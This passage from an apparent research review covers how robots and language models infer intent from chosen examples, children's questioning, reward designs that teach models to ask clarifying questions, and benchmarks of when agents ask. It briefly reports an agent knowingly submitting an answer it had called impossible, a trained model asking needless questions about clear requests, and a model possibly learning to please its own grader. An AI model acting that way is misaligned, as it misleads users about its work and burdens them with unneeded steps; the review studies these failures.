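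A pedagogical reader also considers why the user chose those two. If the user wants all ten reports moved, they could have started with any of 45 pairs. Ten of those pairs contain only 2023 reports and would leave a literal reader's belief in "all ten" at 0.5. The other 35 include a 2024 report and would raise that belief to 1, so a helpful user is twice as likely to choose any one of them. The chance of seeing two 2023 reports is then 10 × 0.5 ÷ (10 × 0.5 + 35 × 1), or 12.5%. If the user wants only the 2023 reports moved, the chance is 100%. The pedagogical reader's belief in "only 2023" therefore rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.125) = 0.89, and it will probably leave the 2024 reports where they are.

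That confidence is misplaced if the user was late for the meeting and picked the first two files in the list. Robotics researchers have studied this problem for years, mostly with simulated people.

### A game in which only one player knows the goal

In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers what a person wants by watching them act. It usually assumes that the person is doing the task as efficiently as possible, as if alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that doing a task efficiently is a poor way to teach it. For example, someone who makes a quick cup of coffee doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is.

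"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models a robot learning what a human wants as a game. The human and the robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. This gives the robot a reason to learn the goal and the human a reason to reveal it.

In one of their examples, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02 to them and one of each is worth 1.00, so somebody working alone would make two staples. But if the person does that, a robot that expects them to choose as if working alone will conclude that they prefer staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the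 robot's.

Making one of each is best when the value of a paperclip is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach well, even if they do the task somewhat less well.

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) gave a robot a way to interpret a person's actions as teaching, based on a model by Shafto and colleagues. In their simulated kitchen, the human wants soup, but the robot at first believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she does nothing. A literal robot assumes she is acting as if she were alone and fails to work out what she wants. A pedagogical robot reasons that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, so it helps her make soup.

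When there were four recipes and the human chose fairly consistently, the pedagogical pair made the right dish 97% of the time and the literal pair 46%. When the human was very erratic, the rates fell to 29% and 24%.

These results compare pairs in which the human teaches and the robot expects teaching with pairs in which neither is true. They don't show what happens when only the human teaches or only the robot expects teaching. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) simulated such a mismatch in a similar kitchen. Robots trained to expect teaching succeeded more than 90% of the time when they got it. The same robots succeeded about 70% of the time when the human acted as if alone, and about 40% when the human also made mistakes.

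### When the robot expects a teacher and doesn't get one

A designer may not know whether users will teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which wrong assumption does less damage, and proved that the answer is the same for every game in which both players share a reward. The proof has three steps:

1. With a human who teaches, the pedagogical robot does at least as well as the literal one, because it is designed to respond as well as possible to such a human.
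2. With a literal robot, a human who teaches does at least as well as one who doesn't, because teaching here means adjusting to help that robot.
3. With a human who doesn't teach, the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogical one, because it is designed for that human.

The best of the four pairings is therefore the pedagogical robot with a human who teaches, and the worst is the same robot with a human who doesn't. The literal robot's two results lie in between, so its performance suffers less if the designer has misjudged the human.

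An example from the same paper shows how the damage happens. Given that people may walk on the pavement, a robot has to work out whether they may also walk on the grass. It sees somebody take the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching is equally likely to take either route, but one who is teaching always takes the grass. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that the grass is allowed, reading the walk literally lowers it to 0.33, and reading it pedagogically lowers it to 0. A robot that reads the walk pedagogically may have ruled out the truth because somebody happened to prefer the pavement, and it would have no reason to ask whether the grass is allowed.

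Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on demonstrations that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people in an earlier experiment. Each person moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The grid had three colours of tile, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per step. Each robot had to infer which colours were safe, out of eight possible combinations.

Some participants earned points only for their own moves. The others knew that another person would watch their demonstration and then attempt a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. This second group was more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

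As the theory predicted, the pedagogical robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogical one with both groups. The theory had predicted that the pedagogical robot would do better with people who were trying to teach, but the literal robot did slightly better with them, by a margin small enough to be due to chance.

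### People who only partly teach

The theory assumes that the pedagogical robot has an accurate model of how people teach. Milli and Dragan used a model that researchers had already fitted to these demonstrations. Even so, it fit better than the literal model for only 70.0% of the people who were asked to teach. The other 30% behaved more like people who were just trying to reach the goal.

A mixed group like this hurts the pedagogical robot more because its results depend heavily on whether the person is teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and 30% didn't, the pedagogical robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. They got the same 90% when they assumed each person mixed teaching and not teaching in their own proportion.

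Partial teaching can't explain the whole result, though, because even at 90%, the pedagogical robot should have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal robot handles those departures better too.

Giving the pedagogical robot the mixed model, which predicted people's moves much better, didn't improve its inferences. Many moves reveal the goal under any sensible model, so predicting how often people make them doesn't help the robot infer it. The robot needs to interpret the ambiguous moves correctly, and a model can predict behavior better overall while being worse at those.

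### Users who can see each guess

Pedagogical reading has done better in experiments where people give examples to a program. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this kind of reading with an unbroken line somewhere in a row of four cells. The user marks the second and third cells as filled, which leaves four possible lines. A literal reader gives each a probability of 0.25. A pedagogical reader gives 0.31 to the line that covers only those two cells and 0.19 to the line that covers all four, because a user with a longer line in mind would more likely have marked its ends.

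Pu and colleagues asked 48 people to get two such programs, presented as robots, to recreate patterns of coloured animals and pebbles on a larger grid. People placed one symbol at a time and communicated their patterns more efficiently to the pedagogical program. In *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (2023), people gave example strings to convey text patterns, such as "one or more *a*s followed by any number of *b*s". They succeeded 93.75% of the time with a program that approximates pedagogical reading and 65.63% of the time with a literal one.

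Milli and Dragan's participants gave demonstrations to a learner they couldn't see, whereas these users saw the program's guess after each example. The users could correct a wrong guess with their next example, and perhaps learn how the program interpreted their examples. This feedback may explain much of the difference, although the tasks differed in other ways too.

Malik and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, knowing which one was designed to expect teaching. That robot did clearly better only on the hardest task, which had five possible recipes. Ten of the 12 people preferred it. Many said they behaved much the same with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out wrong recipes quickly.

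### A robot that nobody can correct

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) answers Milli and Dragan with a different argument, that a literal robot may be impossible to correct by example if it starts with a strong wrong belief.

In one game, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. There are two possible shapes. The first needs both new blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the human wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of 0.2, and the human places a block at the side.

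The human's first move is the only correct one for the first shape and one of two correct moves for the second. A literal robot therefore raises the probability it assigns to the first shape from 0.2 to only 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33. It still assigns the second shape a higher probability, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the human had started on top, the robot would have completed the same wrong shape by adding a block at the side. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the first shape is below one third, the human can't get that shape built.

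A pedagogical robot assumes that somebody who wanted the second shape would have started on top, because that makes the goal clear and takes no extra effort. So it interprets a block at the side as a request for the first shape, regardless of its prior beliefs.

The paper has no human participants and assumes that the human chooses almost perfectly. We can work out what happens in the same game if the human doesn't teach. Say that one person in five wants the first shape, as the robot believes, and that people who want the second start at the side or on top equally often unless they are teaching. These are the shares of games that end with the right shape:

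| | Human who teaches | Human who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical robot | 100% | 60% |
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |

This is the order Milli and Dragan proved. The literal robot's success rate stays at 80% because it never builds the first shape, so the one person in five who wants that shape never gets it. The pedagogical robot can build either shape, but it fails half of the people who want the second one and don't choose their examples to teach the robot. Asking "Another one at the side?" would solve both problems, but neither robot can ask.

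### When both sides are artificial

Designers can avoid the uncertainty about human teachers by building the teacher too. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani did this with two simulated robot arms and three blocks in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022). Suppose the red and green blocks are close together, the blue one is further away, and the goal is to have blue next to green. If the teacher moves the blue block over, the learner could think the goal is to have it next to red. A good teacher moves the green block to the blue one instead.

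They rewarded one teacher during training for demonstrations from which it could recover its own goal. In situations chosen to be ambiguous, 9% of its demonstrations stayed ambiguous, compared with 64% for an ordinary teacher. They gave one of the learners a similar reward for recovering its goals from its own movements. The scores below multiply how often the learner identified the teacher's goal by how often it could reach the goals:

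| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher, ordinary learner | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Pedagogical teacher, ordinary learner | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary teacher, "pragmatic" learner | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogical teacher, "pragmatic" learner | 0.62 | 0.82 |

The training helped most when demonstrations were scarce, as when a user gives two examples and leaves. The third row doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan, even though the special learner did much better than the ordinary one when the teacher wasn't trying to teach. The special learner isn't a pedagogical reader in their sense, because it has no model of the teacher and doesn't assume that the teacher chose the demonstration to be informative. That assumption therefore can't mislead it. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues suggest adding a model of the teacher in future work.

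### Language models as learners and teachers

Unlike the robots in these studies, which follow explicit equations, a language model has no such equation written into it, so researchers have to infer from its answers how it treats examples.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skepticism*, tested whether models distinguish deliberate teaching from information they happen to see. A model playing a student translated a difficult sentence. It then either received feedback from a teacher or caught sight of the teacher's own translation by accident. The numbers show how far its confidence moved when teacher and student shared a reward, with no prompt to reason step by step:

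| Model | Deliberate feedback | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.31 | 0.45 |

Both models made the distinction, but they changed their answers less after deliberate teaching. Chen and colleagues regard this as sensible vigilance, since a teacher may have other motives. That is a good reason for caution when teacher and learner compete, but a weaker one when they share a reward. Preschoolers in the squeaking-toy experiments instead took a deliberate lesson as a sign that there was nothing more to find.

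The two results aren't directly comparable because Chen and colleagues measured how much a model trusts advice, not what it infers from the choice of examples. The models are also old, and each condition had only 30 trials.

*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) puts models in the teacher's position. A learner moves down a network of points, collecting rewards, but knows only some of the connections. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's path, and may reveal one connection. A good teacher works out from the path what the learner doesn't know, while a lazy one just reveals a connection between two high-value points.

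Most of the models scored well, and a calculation that infers the learner's gaps matched their choices better than simpler rules did. So they taught as if they were modelling the learner, though another process could produce the same choices.

Harootonian and colleagues then had the teachers start by marking three connections that the learner probably didn't know. In an earlier experiment, this step had improved people's teaching, and the improvement lasted after the researchers removed the step. The models tended to mark suitable connections, but their later teaching didn't reliably improve and sometimes got worse.

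A model that chooses examples to suit a learner might also be able to work out why a user chose theirs, but this study didn't test that. The most direct test would repeat Xu and Tenenbaum's word-learning experiment with language models. Researchers would give a model the same examples twice, presented once as chosen by a knowledgeable teacher and once as drawn at random, and check whether it generalises more narrowly when the teacher is said to have chosen them. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

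*Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (Vaduguru, Fried and Pu, 2023) probably comes closest to testing whether a model can take into account how examples were chosen. It compared two versions of a small language model that infers text patterns from examples. One was trained on random examples, and the other was trained further on examples that a simulated speaker had picked to be informative. When eleven people tried to convey patterns to both versions, the second was 22.8 percentage points more accurate, and it did as well as a version trained on examples that people had written. So a model can learn to make better use of chosen examples, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would read the same examples differently if it knew that they were random.

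### What a user's silence means

The learners in these studies could not ask about the examples, so what follows about asking is an inference from the same arithmetic, using invented numbers.

The agent with the reports folder could allow for both kinds of user. Suppose it assumes a 70% chance that the user chose the examples carefully and a 30% chance that they took the top two files without thinking. If the two files were at the top of the list, a careless user would have moved them under either interpretation. A careful user would have picked that pair one time in 10 if they wanted to move only the 2023 reports, and one time in 80 if they wanted to move all ten. The agent would then give "only 2023" a probability of 0.55, barely above the literal reader's 0.5.

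If the user instead skipped the top files and took two from further down, carelessness no longer explains the choice, and the belief returns to 0.89. When a mistake takes 30 minutes to fix and a question takes 5, the agent should ask if the user took the top files, because going ahead without asking has an expected loss of about 14 minutes. If the user skipped them, the expected loss is about 3 minutes, so the agent should go ahead.

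Likewise, a user's silence about a detail is evidence that the detail doesn't matter only if the user would probably have mentioned it otherwise. In Fisac and colleagues' kitchen example, doing nothing was informative because the human could have added spinach and had a reason to.

Suppose the agent finds a spreadsheet that links to the 2023 reports and estimates a 50% chance that somebody still uses it. Breaking the links would then mean 30 minutes of repairs. The user hasn't mentioned the spreadsheet.

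| Kind of user | Chance of silence if the links matter | Chance that the links matter, given silence | Expected loss from not asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows about the links and is careful | 10% | 9% | 3 minutes |
| Knows about them but is in a hurry | 80% | 44% | 13 minutes |
| Equally likely to be either | 45% | 31% | 9 minutes |
| Doesn't know about them | 100% | 50% | 15 minutes |

A five-minute question is worth the interruption when the user is hurried, but not when the user is careful and knowledgeable. It is also worth asking when the agent can't tell which kind of user it has, even though a careful user may find the question unnecessary. In the last row, the agent can learn nothing from silence and should ask whoever maintains the spreadsheet instead.

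For the 2024 reports, the agent can ask, "Did you pick these two because they're from 2023?", so it doesn't have to work out what kind of user it has.

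## Teaching children and training models to ask better

Psychologists began trying to improve children's questions in the 1970s, with mixed results. In one early experiment, Denney had children aged 6, 8 and 10 watch an adult play a short game of twenty questions. Some saw the adult ask about whole groups of possibilities, and others saw the adult guess one possibility at a time. Ruggeri and colleagues report in *How to Help Young Children Ask Better Questions?* that the six-year-olds didn't change how they asked, the eight-year-olds copied whichever kind of question they had seen, and the ten-year-olds copied only the better kind. The improvement was gone a week later.

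In 1989, Courage gave children aged 4, 5 and 7 explicit instructions over eight rounds of the game. Ruggeri and colleagues say that only the five-year-olds improved significantly, but Ruggeri, Xu and Lombrozo (2019), in *Effects of explanation on children's question asking*, say that the four-year-olds also asked about groups more often. They add that Courage didn't check how informative those questions were, and a question about two pictures out of 16 is only a little more informative than a question about one.

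Ruggeri, Xu and Lombrozo tried an indirect method with 168 children aged 4 to 7. Before the game, children saw which treats gave a monster a tummy ache, and some had to explain why. To explain this, a child has to look for a feature the bad treats share, and a question about a group needs such a feature. Six- and seven-year-olds who explained needed fewer questions, but explaining didn't help younger children.

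### Giving children the features

In a 2021 experiment, Ruggeri and colleagues showed 125 Californian children aged 4 to 6 a set of 16 monsters with two patterns, four shapes and eight colours, and asked them to find out which kind started a music machine. The experimenter gave 56 of the children the features directly, telling them that the answer could be a pattern, a shape or a colour and listing them all. The other 69 got no list. As in the game about the planet Apres, the best first question was about one of the largest groups, here a pattern, and a question about a colour gained much less information.

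| | No list | List of features |
|---|---|---|
| First question was about a single colour | 63% | 41% |
| All questions about a single colour | 78% | 62% |
| Children who could explain the solution | 46% | 73% |

The list helped only a little. It accounted for 9% of the variation between children in how often they asked about a colour, 5% in how many questions they needed, and 3% in how informative their questions were. Age accounted for more on all three measures. Children with the list asked fewer of the worst questions but did not settle on the best ones. Nobody tested whether the improvement lasted or carried over to new pictures.

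All the children had a reason to be efficient, because they gave up a token for each question and could swap leftover tokens for stickers. Most of those without the list still started by asking about a colour, so wanting to ask fewer questions evidently wasn't enough for them to work out how.

It may also be useful to reuse other people's questions. In *Seeking New Information With Old Questions*, participants often reused earlier questions, and children's questions were about as informative as adults' in one study and only slightly less so in the other. But Denney's six-year-olds also heard good questions and didn't benefit. It may be easier to reuse a particular question than to learn the strategy behind it.

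### Telling children what was unclear

Other training studies have tried to teach children to notice ambiguity. In 1981, the Robinsons compared three ways for an adult to react to a child's ambiguous message: guess, ask "Which one?", or say exactly what was unclear. The last was the one that helped children understand why the message had failed. A guess hides the problem, and "Which one?" gets the missing detail but leaves the child to work out that the original message was ambiguous.

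*Enhancing Preschoolers' Understanding of Ambiguity in Communication* (Carmiol and Vinden, 2013) found something similar with three- and four-year-olds. A doll watched the experimenter hide a plate, a spoon or a cup in a box, then told another doll either "the plate is in the box" or just "it's in the box". The child had to say whether the second doll knew what was in the box. Before training, all 46 children in the analysis said after every message that the second doll knew.

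The children then watched 12 more messages over two sessions, eight of them ambiguous. After an ambiguous message, the listening doll said nothing to one group. It told another group that it didn't know what was in the box. It told the last group this too, but added that the speaker hadn't told it which object was there, and asked whether it was the plate, the spoon or the cup. The final test had two clear messages and two ambiguous ones.

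| Feedback during training | Judged both clear messages correctly | Judged all four messages correctly | Explained what was wrong with an ambiguous message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| "I don't know" | 7 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| "I don't know", and why | 15 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

Children who heard only "I don't know" often started to doubt clear messages as well, but those who also heard the reason did not. The groups were small, and the difference between the two kinds of feedback was statistically significant for the clear messages and the explanations but not for the ambiguous messages alone.

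The training didn't carry over to partly covered pictures, where only three or four children in each group recognised that a view was ambiguous. Carmiol and Vinden also can't tell whether hearing the possibilities or hearing the explanation made the difference. The children were judging what one doll said to another, and nobody tested whether they went on to ask more questions themselves.

### Why ratings can discourage questions

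Developers usually train AI assistants partly on people's preferences. A rater reads a conversation and picks the better of two possible replies. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices, and developers then train the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that rating only the next reply discourages questions. The rater has to compare a complete answer with a question that hasn't yet produced one. They instead let the conversation run for another turn and score the question by the answer it leads to.

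Suppose ten users tell an agent to clean up the old reports folder. Four want the reports archived, three want them deleted, two want them sorted and one wants them renamed. An agent that archives without asking satisfies four users. If it asks whether they want to keep the files, then deletes them for the three who say no and archives them for everyone else, it satisfies seven. Asking which of the four actions they want satisfies all ten. The three replies score 0.4, 0.7 and 1. If all ten users had wanted the reports archived, asking first and archiving immediately would tie, and Zhang and colleagues break ties in favor of the direct answer so that the model doesn't learn to ask needlessly.

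They tested this on trivia questions with three small models. Each model learned from examples to ask a clarifying question, and then trained further on rankings of its own questions. One version got the rankings from an existing reward model built on 3.8 million preferences between single replies. Another got them from how well the conversation ended. These are the scores for the final answers, on a scale from 0 to 100:

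| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of questions only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Examples, then single-reply rankings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Examples, then outcome rankings | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Outcomes were clearly the better guide to which question to ask. But every model in this comparison always asked something, so the results don't show that raters prefer answers to questions. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites more direct evidence from a 2023 study by Shaikh and colleagues, in which preference training was associated with fewer follow-up questions. That is a correlation, and Zhang and colleagues call their own explanation speculation. It is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that single-reply ratings are the main reason models don't ask.

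Learning when to ask proved harder. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer. Its choices matched 53.7% of people's labels of which questions were ambiguous, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It did better at answering directly when it had the right answer to a clear question (61.9% against 55.4%). The reward favours asking when the model can use the reply, which isn't quite the same as asking when a person would see an ambiguity.

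### Rewarding what a question leads to

STaR-GATE, from earlier in 2024, also judged questions by their results. GPT-4 read a description of an invented person and wrote an ideal reply to a request from them, such as a request for a wine to go with steak. A small model that hadn't seen the description then questioned a simulated user in ten conversations. Andukuri and colleagues kept the conversation that made the ideal reply most probable, trained the model on it and repeated the process. After two rounds, the trained model's replies beat the original model's on 72% of tasks, where 50% would mean no improvement.

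This reward doesn't teach a model when to stop asking. Andukuri and colleagues warn that a model trained only on good questions may lose the ability to answer and keep asking instead, so they added the model's own final replies to the training conversations. *TO-GATE* (2025) trains the questions and the final reply together and reports better results than STaR-GATE.

*CollabLLM* (2025) simulates several ways the conversation could continue after a reply and scores each whole conversation against the user's goal. A question can then get credit for a benefit that arrives several turns later, if the simulated user behaves enough like a real one.

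### Rewarding each missing detail

A reward for the outcome doesn't say which detail the model should have asked about. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, therefore built a checklist into the reward. A model removed details from existing test questions and listed what it had removed. During training, another model compared each reply with the list:

| What the model does | Reward |
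|---|---|
| Answers too early | −2 |
| Asks about none of the missing details | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of them | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | 1 |
| On the last turn, answers correctly | 1 |
| On the last turn, answers wrongly | −1 |
| On the last turn, is still asking | −2 |

If the agent with the reports folder needed to know what "clean up" and "old" meant, it would lose 0.8 points for asking "Can you tell me more?" and gain 1 point for a question that covered both.

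Zhao and colleagues trained a small Qwen model this way and tested it on 400 incomplete questions about maths, medicine, science and general reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%, and the share of its answers given after it had found out every missing detail rose from 21.4% to 67.9%. Prompting the untrained model to ask first raised accuracy only to 49.1%.

Better questions may not explain all of this improvement. The trained model's average accuracy on complete questions from the same four sources also rose, from about 56% to 74%. The same model gave the rewards, simulated the user and graded the test, so the trained model may partly have learned to produce responses which that model scores highly.

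Training also made the model ask needless questions. On a separate set of requests, the untrained model answered all the clear ones directly, while the trained model answered only 62.5% of them directly. The published percentages are consistent with a set of just eight clear requests, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. But a drop isn't surprising, because every training request had details missing and the model was never rewarded for answering a complete request straight away.

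### Separate rewards for when and what to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward the two decisions separately. Their method, CIGAsk, has three parts:

- **The answer:** a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the final answer matches the correct one.
- **When to ask:** a bonus of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and a penalty of 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly gets neither.
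- **What to ask:** 0.3 times the amount by which the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer.

The last part resembles the reward that Deng and colleagues used, but with the correct answer in place of the user's goal. A fixed earlier copy of the model estimates the probability of that answer with and without the user's reply in the conversation, and this part of the reward is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities.

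In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward" from a table that covers both 2018 and 2019. The user means 2019, and the answer is 73,260. Suppose the fixed copy gives that figure a probability of 0.4 without the user's reply and 0.9 with the reply "as of December 31, 2019" (both numbers are invented). The natural logarithm of 0.9 ÷ 0.4 is 0.81, so asking which period the user meant earns 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.24. An untrained model asked for "more context" instead. The user only repeated the request, so the model's question would earn about 0, and the model then gave the wrong figure.

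| Request | What the model does | Answer | When to ask | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Asks which period, then answers correctly | 1 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Ambiguous | Asks for more context, then answers wrongly | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | Answers correctly by luck | 1 | −0.3 | – |
| Ambiguous | Answers wrongly without asking | 0 | −0.3 | – |
| Clear | Answers correctly without asking | 1 | 0 | – |
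| Clear | Asks needlessly, then answers correctly | 1 | −0.3 | 0 |

The second row shows that the timing bonus isn't enough by itself, because a useless question earns it too. In training, the first two scores apply to the whole conversation, while the score for what to ask applies only to the question that earned it. The model tries each request five times, and training makes better-than-average attempts more likely.

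Li and colleagues removed parts of the reward to see what each one taught. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,952 questions about company accounts:

| Reward | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| No reward for when to ask | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| No reward for what to ask | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
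| Answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The timing bonus did the most to make the model ask questions, and the score for what to ask improved its answers. Without the timing bonus, the questions also failed about twice as often, for instance because the model asked something and then answered it itself. When the model scored its own questions as it changed during training, instead of having a fixed copy score them, the answer score fell to 0.607 and the model asked for clarification on only 23.3% of ambiguous questions.

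The full version still asks for clarification too often. About 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. If the same were true of the test questions, the model would ask for clarification usefully about 14 times and needlessly about 22 times in every 100 questions. On two sets of ordinary trivia, though, it asked for clarification on fewer than 10% of the questions. The method also needs somebody to label which training questions are ambiguous, and a cooperative simulated user who knows exactly what was meant.

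### Explanations and rewards

A child who hears "I don't know what's in the box" learns that a message failed, and learns why if the speaker also lists the possibilities. Rewarding a model only for its final answer is like saying "I don't know" without listing them. A low reward shows that something went wrong, but the cause could be a missing question, a poor one or a mistake in arithmetic.

Studies of both children and models give reasonable evidence that feedback on the result alone is too little. Few children passed Carmiol and Vinden's test after hearing only that the listener didn't know, and when Li and colleagues rewarded only their model's answers, it rarely asked about ambiguous questions.

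But rewarding the outcome can work well once a model is already asking, as it did for Zhang and colleagues. It also worked in *Socratic Students* (Ambati, Niu and colleagues, 2025), which had small models ask a stronger one about maths and programming problems, then trained them on the questions most often followed by a correct solution. This raised the share of maths problems solved within five tries by up to 54.7 percentage points. In both studies the model had to ask something, so the reward only had to pick out the better questions. Li and colleagues' model had never asked anything when its reward training began, so there were no questions to reinforce.

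Ambati and colleagues also tried explicit feedback, in which the stronger model pointed out mistakes in a small model's first attempt. On maths problems, this raised success by 21.5 points for one small model and 18.3 for the other. Both gains came before the small models had asked any questions, so they show that corrections help with solving problems but not whether corrections lead to better questions.

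The similarity between the children's overcorrection and the model's is only suggestive. Children who heard "I don't know" began to doubt clear messages, and Zhao and colleagues' model began to question clear requests. Both had practised mostly or entirely on unclear ones. But the children who heard the reason had the same practice, and almost all of them still judged the clear messages correctly. The explanation may have kept them from overcorrecting. None of the model studies tests this, because the model receives even Zhao and colleagues' checklist only as a number.

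For a closer comparison, researchers would give copies of one model the same unclear requests and vary the feedback as Carmiol and Vinden did. Some copies would get no feedback, some would be told "I don't know what you mean", and some would get a sentence that names the possible meanings. Researchers should then test the copies on a different kind of task, since the children's learning didn't transfer. Zhao and colleagues' model, trained on maths and medicine, improved on science and reasoning questions, but those had the same format as its training. Li and colleagues retrained their model for each new set of clarification questions.

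## Testing whether an AI system asks well

Suppose a user asks an AI system to "clean up" a reports folder and wants the old reports archived. One agent asks what "clean up" means and then archives them. Another archives them without asking, because that seems the most likely meaning. Both agents get full marks on a test that checks only where the files end up, although the second would have archived the reports even if the user had wanted something else.

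*EGOUSEBENCH* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents succeed this way. The agents shopped and looked up tutorials on copies of popular websites while watching video from the user's wearable camera. In 28 of the tasks, the user could have meant any of several objects in view. The agent could ask about this, and the reply to its first question always identified the object.

Four models succeeded in 78 of 112 attempts at these tasks. The researchers read all 78 successes and found that in 69, at least two objects still fitted the request when the model made its choice. These included 20 of GPT-6.1 Terra's 23 successes and 18 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 21. Six models asked a question in only three of their combined 168 attempts.

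Terra was right in 22 of the 27 attempts in which it didn't ask. Choosing between two objects at random would be right about half the time, so it is slightly unfair to call these lucky guesses. Terra could probably distinguish the likelier object to some extent. Its accuracy may also be good enough for a shopping cart, since the user can remove a wrong item. But the score doesn't show whether Terra took that into account or failed to detect a second object.

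### Gaps that an agent can't guess

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tried to make lucky guesses almost impossible. Trained annotators planted three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. About 42% of the gaps are missing information, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't say what counts as quick. Another 36% are ambiguities, and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names southern ones.

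Each gap had to be realistic, stop the agent from doing the task correctly, and have one definite answer that the agent couldn't find or guess. Filling one gap couldn't reveal the answer to another. Every task went through five or six rounds of human review. The researchers also tested models on the tasks and kept a task only if models almost always failed without help and at least one model usually succeeded when given all the answers.

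Most gaps appear only after the work has begun. Claude Opus 4.6 found 63% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the description. When an agent asks a question, another model compares it with the list of gaps. If the question targets one of them, the model returns the answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question".

With full information, the models passed 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide whether to ask, they passed 4% to 24%. The table shows the second condition, in percent:

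| Model | Databases: tasks passed | Gaps found | Relevant questions | Software: tasks passed | Gaps found | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 | 15 | 25 | 3 | 26 | 69 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 17 | 23 | 38 | 2 | 31 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 60 | 47 | 7 | 38 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38 | 62 | 62 | 12 | 36 | 28 |

The drop is steep partly because an agent fails the whole task if it leaves even one gap unresolved. An agent with an independent 62% chance of finding each of four gaps will find all four in 15% of attempts. Over three attempts, it has a 38% chance of finding all four at least once, which is the same as Claude's pass rate on databases. Gemini's result also fits this calculation, but the GPT models passed more database tasks than it predicts.

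Elfeki and colleagues had a model sort more than 3,600 failed attempts by what went wrong. The GPT models seldom detected missing information. They asked fewer than two questions per task, and their failures came mostly from acting confidently on wrong beliefs. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad, but only 2.7 per software task. Claude explored at length without taking the decisive step, and sometimes submitted an answer after stating that the task was impossible.

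Elfeki and colleagues report that Claude knowingly submitted a bad answer in 9 of 20 cases (45%) of one type of failure, all on database tasks where it had no way to ask. When it could ask, it did so in 8 of 20. They also describe these patterns as stable traits of each model family, but the table gives some reason to doubt this, since Claude asked the largest share of relevant questions about databases and the smallest about software.

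### The Ask-F1 score

HiL-Bench scores an agent's questions with Ask-F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that the agent resolves by asking.

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

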